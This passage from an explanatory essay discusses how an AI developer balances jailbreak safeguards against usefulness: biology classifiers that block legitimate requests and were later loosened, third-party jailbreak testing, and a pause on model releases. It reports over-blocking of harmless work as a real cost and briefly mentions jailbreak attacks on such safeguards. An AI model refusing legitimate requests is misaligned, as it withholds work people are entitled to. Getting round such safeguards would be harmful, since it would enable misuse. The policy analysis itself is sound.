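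Anthropic has kept adjusting the balance since then. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* (Montti, 2026) reports that the company restored worldwide access to Fable 5 around the start of July with a new classifier that could cause false alarms. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August it cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology.

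FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, so its result applies to the stricter biology safeguards. The newer, looser safeguards may be just as robust, if nearly all the extra requests that the stricter ones blocked were harmless. They may also allow some attacks that the stricter ones stopped. Only repeating the test on the new version could settle this.

In these cases, users lose access to the model's abilities, which remain intact. Anthropic offers the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers under the name Claude Mythos 5. A biologist without that kind of access still gets an answer from a less capable model. Better classifiers can reduce this loss, but they can't eliminate it while some legitimate requests look the same as malicious ones. Checking who the user is, as Anthropic does for Mythos 5, partly solves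 that problem.

### Releases that have to wait

Safeguards take time to build, and a finished model may have to wait for them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced in November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, writes that the pause is meant to ensure that safety and security measures keep up with development.

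This is separate from the delay to Anthropic's next training run, which got more attention. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) quotes a report that the company had put off pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. That delay affects a model that doesn't exist yet, while the release pause keeps the public from using new models. The pause is therefore closer to a sacrifice for jailbreak robustness, although safety and security measures cover more than jailbreaks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* mentions a clearer case, in which a leading laboratory delayed a launch until it could deploy stronger biological and cyber safeguards.

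The harm from waiting is hard to quantify, but customers go without a better model and competitors get a chance to catch up. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. A developer under more financial pressure might not be willing to do the same.

A more capable model can do more damage each time a jailbreak succeeds, so an attack success rate that was acceptable for one model may be too high for the next. The pause therefore doesn't imply that the new models are easier to jailbreak than the old ones. If a new model is as robust as its predecessor but could give an attacker twice as much useful help, its developer would have to halve the success rate to keep the expected harm the same. Capability gains can thus make safeguards inadequate without weakening them, and the developer then has to improve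 them or hold the model back.
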